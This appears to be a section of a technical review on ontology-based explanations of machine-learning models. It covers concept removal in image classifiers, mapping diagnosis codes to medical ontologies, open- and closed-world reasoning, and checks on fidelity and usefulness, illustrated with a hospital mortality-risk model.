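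The percentage drop that Russo and colleagues use for evaluation counts every increase in confidence as 0. If removing a concept lowers confidence by 40% in half of the images and raises it by 40% in the other half, the average drop is therefore 20%, although the effects cancel. Their example query also retrieves the average signed change, which would be about 0 if the original confidence was similar in both halves. Because the ontology stores the result for every image, an analyst can then look for what distinguishes the two halves, which would be impossible with only the averages.

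In another experiment, Russo and colleagues removed the three most influential concepts for each of five models that match images with text. For one model, CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 69% to 23% after one removal and to 7% after three. They adjusted the ranking of concepts for size, but removing random regions of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from losing any image content. For volleyball pictures, all the models shown relied on hair, and two also responded to smiling faces. A developer could use such results to look for unwanted cues.

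### Does the ontology improve the explanations?

Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence in three forms: as plain text, as JSON (a common format for structured data) and as an ontology it could query. It wrote reports on five randomly chosen classes. Four other language models and 30 online workers rated the reports from 1 to 5 for how well a set of images supported them:

| Form of the evidence | People | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 235B | Gemma 27B | Average |
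|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.31 |
| JSON | 4.33 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.23 |
| Ontology | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.78 |

All the judges gave the ontology version the highest average rating, but the evidence is weak. If each language model rated each of the five reports once, the difference between 4.60 and 4.80 is one point on one report. People rated the ontology version only 0.15 points higher than plain text, and the last column gives their average the same weight as one language model's. Gemma is also not a fully independent judge, because a Gemma model of the same size proposed the concepts.

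The cause of the difference is unclear too. The language model could query the ontology for totals and averages, which it could not do with the text or the JSON file. An ordinary database might have the same advantage, so the comparison would need to include one with the same facts and queries to show whether the ontology's logic contributes anything.

The ratings also do not measure how faithful the reports are to the classifier, because the judges compared the reports with images, not with the classifier's behaviour. Pictures of macaws would seem to support a report that a classifier recognises macaws by their beaks, even if the classifier ignored beaks. Russo and colleagues describe the human ratings as a check on the language models' judgements, not as a formal user study.

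To test faithfulness, a researcher could give people or language models only the reports and ask them to predict how removing a given concept from new images will change the classifier's output. Comparing their predictions with the classifier's actual outputs would then show which version of the report is most accurate.

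## Choosing and checking the parts of an explanation system

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days of admission. Its features are the patient's age and the diagnosis codes from this admission and the year before. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses similar models to compare hospitals. An auditor wants to know which kinds of illness the hospital's model relies on across all patients, and a clinician wants to know why it gives one patient, Oskar, a risk of 46%. Oskar is in septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by an infection.

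### Which ontology to use

A standard ontology comes with maintained definitions and often with tables that link it to diagnosis codes. The builder still has to check how many codes it covers and how much of their meaning survives. Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in transformation*, checked both for 585 kidney-related ICD codes. They linked the codes to Phecodes (groups of ICD codes made for research), SNOMED CT, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and OMIM, a catalogue of inherited disorders. Three kidney specialists then rated each match from the labels alone. The last column follows from their counts:

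| Target | Codes with a match | Matches rated good | Share of all 585 codes with a good match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phecodes | 95% | 22% | 21% |
| SNOMED CT | 35% | 99% | 34% |
| HPO | 12% | 99% | 12% |
| OMIM | 13% | 96% | 12% |

Phecodes have by far the highest coverage, but the specialists rated 39% of the matches as poor, and one Phecode combines 51 ICD codes. SNOMED CT almost always preserves the meaning. It has more than 360,000 concepts, according to *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), so its low coverage here probably comes more from the conversion table than from missing concepts. A builder could raise coverage by mapping the remaining codes by hand.

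Counting codes is also a poor way to set a coverage requirement, because a few codes may account for most of a model's behaviour. A better measure weights each feature j by the size of its Shapley value φⱼ, added up over many patients:

coverage = Σ |φⱼ| over features with a concept / Σ |φⱼ| over all features.

If 950 of 1,000 codes have a concept but the other 50 carry 30% of the total importance, coverage is 70%, not 95%. The builder should find or create a concept for every influential feature, and the explanation should list any features that still lack one as "not in the ontology" instead of leaving them out.

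Some distinctions have to be added to a standard ontology. US hospitals mark whether a patient already had a condition on admission, because a condition that arises later may be a complication of the treatment. In *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models*, Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues (2019) added these marks to Medicare's model for heart attack patients, and its C statistic rose from 0.720 to 0.768. The C statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. If the hospital's model uses the marks, an ontology that covers only diseases cannot express what the model has learned. The builder can add a concept such as PresentOnAdmission and keep the standard ontology for the rest.

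Language models can draft a whole ontology, but the drafts often lack the logical relations between concepts that an explanation needs most. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 118 competency questions, which are questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. To answer "Which plants eat animals?", for example, the ontology needs the concept CarnivorousPlant and two axioms, CarnivorousPlant ⊑ Plant and CarnivorousPlant ⊑ ∃eats.Animal. Compared with the relevant parts of six existing ontologies, the drafts had an average F1 score of 59.7% for concepts, 31.8% for roles and other properties, and 16.7% for the subsumptions that a reasoner could derive. They contained at least one of the required axioms for 63% of the questions, but all of the required axioms for only 2.1%.

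The drafts often lacked intermediate levels. For a water-supply ontology, the models wrote axioms such as Sensor ⊑ Asset but missed the chain from WaterMeter through Meter and Sensor to Device. A hospital ontology with the same fault might place SepticShock directly under Finding. An explanation could then name only Oskar's exact diagnosis or a category too vague to be useful.

These scores are probably somewhat too low, because the comparison counts a correct axiom as wrong if it is built differently from the reference. The nine models came from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial systems. Letting the models repair their drafts with a reasoner and a program that detects common modelling mistakes raised the average share of required axioms from 18.3% to 24.2%.

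People also seem better at deciding which questions an ontology has to answer. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) found that questions written by ontology engineers were the most suitable. They were easier to read than those from language models, and only they captured requirements that the source text left implicit. People could reasonably write the questions, with a language model proposing concepts and specialists checking the hierarchy. If the language model also supplies SNOMED CT codes, a program has to check every one against the current release. Born and colleagues found almost no relationship between how common a concept is and how often models invent a code for it (correlation −0.04), so checking only rare concepts would miss most errors.

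### Where the ontology enters

The methods in the preceding sections use an ontology at six different points. Each point allows some promises to the reader and rules out others:

| Entry point | Example | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | A model trained on disease groups | The explanation names the model's actual inputs | All codes in a group have the same effect |
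| Model's structure | DCell | A group of units receives information only from its concept's features | The units represent the concept |
| Sampling | Doctor XAI | Related features change together | The altered patients are realistic, or the surrogate matches the model for the real patient |
| Surrogate's learning rule | Trepan Reloaded | Every question in the tree has a concept | Features missing from the tree do not matter |
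| Language of the search | Rules over annotated examples | Every rule uses the ontology's terms and has a known list of exceptions in the data | The model uses those properties, or the rule holds for new patients |
| Wording | Rephrasing a list of important codes | The calculation behind the explanation stays the same | The new wording is true |

The guarantee for structure requires a network that cannot bypass the concept. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* uses a softer method that adds a code's broader groups to the numbers representing the code, or links the code to them in a graph. The network still receives the original code, so it can ignore the groups. The guarantee for the search language becomes stronger if a program checks a rule against every possible input, as Papi and colleagues require, but this is too slow for most large models.

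The hospital's model already exists, so the builder can't use the first two entry points. For the auditor, the builder could search for rules over past patients. For the clinician, the builder could mask related codes together in the records of Oskar and similar patients.

A hospital that is about to train a new model could use disease groups as features. The explanations would then match the inputs exactly, but the predictions may get worse. Krumholz and colleagues compared three levels of detail for patients admitted with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. All the models below use the marks for conditions present on admission and separate current from earlier diagnoses. The table gives the C statistic, with the number of variables in brackets:

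| Features | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's selected broad groups | 0.783 (48) | 0.710 (44) | 0.755 (68) |
| All 201 condition categories | 0.810 (408) | 0.756 (406) | 0.783 (406) |
| Selected individual codes | 0.826 (146) | 0.776 (172) | 0.804 (182) |

The models with individual codes did best with fewer than half as many variables as the models with all categories. A program had picked their codes from a much larger pool, so the selection may account for part of the gain. They were also trained on hundreds of thousands of admissions, and groups may work better with less data. *Effects of aggregation of drug and diagnostic codes* found that grouping may help correct for differences between patients in small studies or when the outcome is rare, although this probably varies by setting.

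### How general the concepts should be

The builder can state one finding at several levels of the hierarchy. *SMI* (2026) arranges diagnoses in five levels: major category, sub-category, clinical group, three-digit ICD code and full ICD code. The clinical groups come from the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a widely used grouping of ICD codes. In an example from *dxpr*, a program for preparing patient records, the CCS group "shock" includes the ICD-9 codes 785.50, 785.52 (septic shock) and 785.59. The three-digit code 785, "symptoms involving cardiovascular system", is broader than this CCS group because it also includes palpitations.

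Suppose the builder removes each of these codes from many records and measures how far the predicted risk falls. The table shows how much each code had added:

| Level | Explanation for Oskar | Effect of the codes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 785.52 | The risk is high because the record contains septic shock | +25 percentage points |
| CCS group | The risk is high because the record contains a form of shock | +18 to +25 points |
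| 785 | The risk is high because the record contains a cardiovascular symptom | −1 to +25 points |

The clinician needs the first version because septic shock and shock caused by heart failure require different treatment. The auditor can use the second, which is shorter than a list of codes and roughly true of each code. The third is misleading because it suggests that palpitations would have the same effect. Its average would also mislead the auditor. If 900 of 1,000 patients under 785 have palpitations and 100 have septic shock, the average effect is 0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · 25 = 1.6 points, which makes the concept seem unimportant. Krumholz and colleagues also distrust groups because common codes can hide the effect of rare ones.

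This suggests starting with the full codes and moving up as long as the codes under the new concept have similar effects. *A Data-Driven Method to Discriminate Limb Salvage from Other Combat-Related Extremity Trauma*, a study of wounded soldiers, compared how well codes of different lengths identified later amputations and chose three digits for diagnoses and four for procedures. A builder can make the same comparison using the fidelity of the explanation as the criterion.

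### What a missing diagnosis means

Patient records mostly list findings and rarely list what a patient does not have. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement that is neither recorded nor derivable is unknown, while under the *closed-world assumption* it is false. Description logics and OWL use the open-world assumption, while ordinary databases usually use the closed-world one.

*A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) illustrates the difference between closed-world and open-world queries with a table of foods and their allergens. A closed-world query for foods without gluten returns soy sauce, cream and peanuts, because the table lists no gluten for them. An open-world query returns a food only if someone has stated that it contains no gluten. The open-world query is safer here, since most soy sauce is brewed with wheat.

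Suppose the hospital's model gives a high risk to patients who are in shock and have no code for hypertension (high blood pressure). It could learn this if busy staff often leave chronic illnesses out of the records of very sick patients. A program proposes the rule

Shock(x), ¬Hypertension(x) → HighRisk(x).

Here is what happens for three patients in shock:

| Patient | Record | Open-world reading | Closed-world reading |
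|---|---|---|---|
| Oskar | Nothing about hypertension | Unknown, so the rule does not apply | Absent, so the rule applies |
| Petra | Hypertensive heart disease | Present, so the rule does not apply | Present, so the rule does not apply |
| Quentin | A test ruled out hypertension | Absent, so the rule applies | Absent, so the rule applies |

The model gives both Oskar and Quentin a high risk. Under the open-world reading, the rule covers only Quentin and has a recall of 0.5. Under the closed-world reading, its recall is 1, but the clinician reads that Oskar does not have hypertension, which nobody has checked.

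A *local closed-world assumption* solves this problem. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes it as applying the open-world reading in general and the closed-world reading only to chosen concepts or roles. The builder can add a concept HypertensionCode for patients whose record contains a code for hypertension, and apply the closed-world reading only to that concept. The record is complete about its own contents, so "Oskar is in shock, and his record has no code for hypertension" is certainly true. This rule is also more useful to the auditor, who can see that the model responds to what staff write down.

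The program has to apply the closed-world reading after the reasoner has finished. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of how language models handle the three readings, states this order explicitly: first apply all rules until nothing new follows, then decide about the facts that remain unstated. If the program applied the closed-world reading first, it would find no entry for hypertension in Petra's record and add that she does not have it. The reasoner would then derive from her heart disease that she does, contradicting the added fact.

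### How much reasoning to allow

The option that needs the least computation is to work out the hierarchy once and store it. A reasoner does this by *classification*, which arranges all named concepts by subsumption. If each of SNOMED CT's 360,000 concepts had 30 more general ones, there would be about 11 million pairs to store, which would fit easily in a laptop's memory. To explain Oskar's septic shock as a form of shock, the system then only has to look up the pair. Most of the articles in Ghidalia and colleagues' review used only subsumption.

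Conditions that involve a role, such as "any disorder due to diabetes", require *instance retrieval* rather than a lookup. Instance retrieval finds all the individuals that certainly belong to a concept. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) describes both tasks. In EL, retrieval remains feasible even for large ontologies.

Reasoning can take much longer once the ontology contains "or". Suppose a patient's record has 20 vague codes, each of which could mean either of two illnesses. In the worst case, the reasoner has to consider about a million (2²⁰) combinations for that one patient. Reasoners have shortcuts that usually avoid this, but the builder can't predict how long a particular record will take.

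Because the auditor can wait overnight for an answer but the clinician needs one within seconds, the builder can give the auditor the full ontology and the clinician a smaller one with only the EL axioms. Under the open-world reading, adding axioms never removes a conclusion, so everything in the clinician's explanation also follows from the auditor's ontology. This does not hold for closed concepts. If hypertension is closed and only the full ontology implies that Petra has it, the smaller one will treat it as absent. Any concept that the builder closes therefore needs the same axioms in both versions.

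### Tree, rule, axiom or prose

A decision tree shows all its paths, so it suits an auditor who wants to see how the model treats different kinds of patient. A rule is shorter and can include its exceptions. A reasoner can check an explanation written as an axiom against the ontology, but few clinicians can read axioms. Prose is the easiest format for people to read, although it is also the hardest for a program to check.

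In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models produce such forms themselves. They used four models that accept images: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model saw one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes of everyday objects, textures, flowers or pets, and then had to classify a new picture. The models answered in five formats, ranging from a bare label to description-logic axioms that define each class by its visible features.

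Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy averaged over the four models:

| Form | Accuracy | No invented details | Easy to understand | Distinguishes the classes | Logically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 93.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Prose | 93.6% | 4.46 | 4.95 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 4.81 | 4.99 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
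| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 4.77 | 4.92 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Description-logic axioms | 90.1% | 4.40 | 3.97 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the loss in accuracy comes from one small model. Qwen3 VL 8B's accuracy fell from 95.1% without an explanation to 83.0% with axioms, while the combined accuracy of the other three models fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. One of them, LLaMA 4 Scout, improved slightly. Builders should therefore test a structured format on their own model before rejecting it.

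The drop in explanation quality is larger. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that distinguished the classes well, but this correlation was weaker for axioms (0.21) than for the other three forms (0.30 to 0.35). Coherence also correlated with correct answers for prose (0.36) but hardly at all for axioms (0.04), so a coherent derivation did not indicate that the classification was right.

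Three of the researchers scored 192 of the explanations themselves, and the average of their scores correlated above 0.60 with the automatic scores on six of the nine criteria. These scores measure how well an explanation fits the picture, not whether the model relied on the features it named. The models also had to invent their axioms without an existing ontology, so the study is not evidence against using axioms from a reasoner.

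It makes sense for the hospital to have the explanation program produce and store a rule or axiom, then generate the prose from it. *Towards Self-explanatory Ontology Visualization with Contextual Verbalization* (2016) describes an ontology editor in which a user selects part of a diagram and sees its axioms written as sentences. Fixed templates of this kind sound stiff but preserve the logic. A language model writes more fluently, but is more likely to make errors as the derivation gets more complex. In tests for *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), language models explained derivations from SNOMED CT less well than those from a food ontology and an extended Gene Ontology, where most axioms only place one named concept under another.

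The clinician and the auditor also need different amounts of text. Chari and colleagues report from their work with physicians that users prefer interactive explanations that answer their questions over the model's explanation alone. They also cite studies in which experts already knew the background and did not always want more of it. The clinician should therefore see one sentence about Oskar's septic shock and be able to request the codes and the rule. The auditor should see the rules with their coverage and exceptions.

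### Checks before anyone relies on the explanations

The builder should first measure fidelity on real patients admitted after the explanation program was finished. The auditor needs separate figures for high-risk and low-risk patients, and the clinician needs figures for patients similar to Oskar. If fidelity is low from the start, the explanation does not match the model and nobody should use it. If fidelity was high on earlier patients and has fallen, the patients or the coding may have changed. Krumholz and colleagues, for example, used only data from before US hospitals replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10, because combining the two was impractical. An ICD-9 mapping would have matched no concepts in the newer records.

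The next check is to change a concept and run the model again. To test "shock", the builder removes all codes for shock from many records and compares the risks before and after. The auditor needs the average change and its spread, and the clinician needs the change for Oskar. If the risk hardly changes, the model may be using something that merely occurs together with shock, or a second concept, such as blood infection, may be taking its place. Removing both concepts distinguishes these two cases, because the risk will then fall only if the model was using at least one of them. If removing a concept that the explanation does not mention lowers the risk, the explanation is incomplete.

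The builder can test whether the medical content contributes anything by using a shuffled ontology, the control described earlier for ontology-shaped networks. The builder shuffles the codes among the groups and repeats the procedure, perhaps 100 times. If r of the 100 shuffled versions reach at least the fidelity of the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about (r + 1)/101, which is 1% for r = 0 and 31% for r = 30. In the second case, random groupings of the same shape often do as well, so the fidelity is not good evidence that the model has learned medical categories. The concept names may still make the explanation easier to read, but only a test with people can show this.

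For the fourth check, the builder repeats the explanation with a second ontology. CCS and Phecodes suit this check because both group the same ICD codes, as *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* describes. Their concepts have different names and boundaries, so the builder should compare the sets of codes or patients that the explanations cover, for example by measuring their overlap. If one version attributes a patient's risk to kidney disease and the other to high blood pressure, the result depends on how each ontology groups the codes. In that case, the builder should show the clinician the individual codes and show the auditor only the findings that appear in both versions. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because any errors in the codes affect both groupings.

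The last check is to have people use the explanations for their actual task. The auditor could try to find a fault that the builder has planted in a copy of the model. The clinician could decide how far to trust the predicted risk for a series of patients, including some for whom it is wrong. A comparison group should get the same explanations without the ontology. The user study in Trepan Reloaded compared trees this way, but its questions were about the trees, not the model.

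If auditors find the fault no more often with the ontology, it adds work without helping them. If clinicians follow wrong predictions more often when they see an explanation, the hospital should not show it, even if they like it. The test also needs enough suitable participants. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, many studies relied on paid online workers or students, and most had fewer than 100 participants. Suppose each person answers one question, and the ontology raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 85%. The builder needs about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital will rarely find that many auditors or clinicians, so each participant has to work through several cases. With too few answers, finding no difference would not show that the ontology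 is useless.
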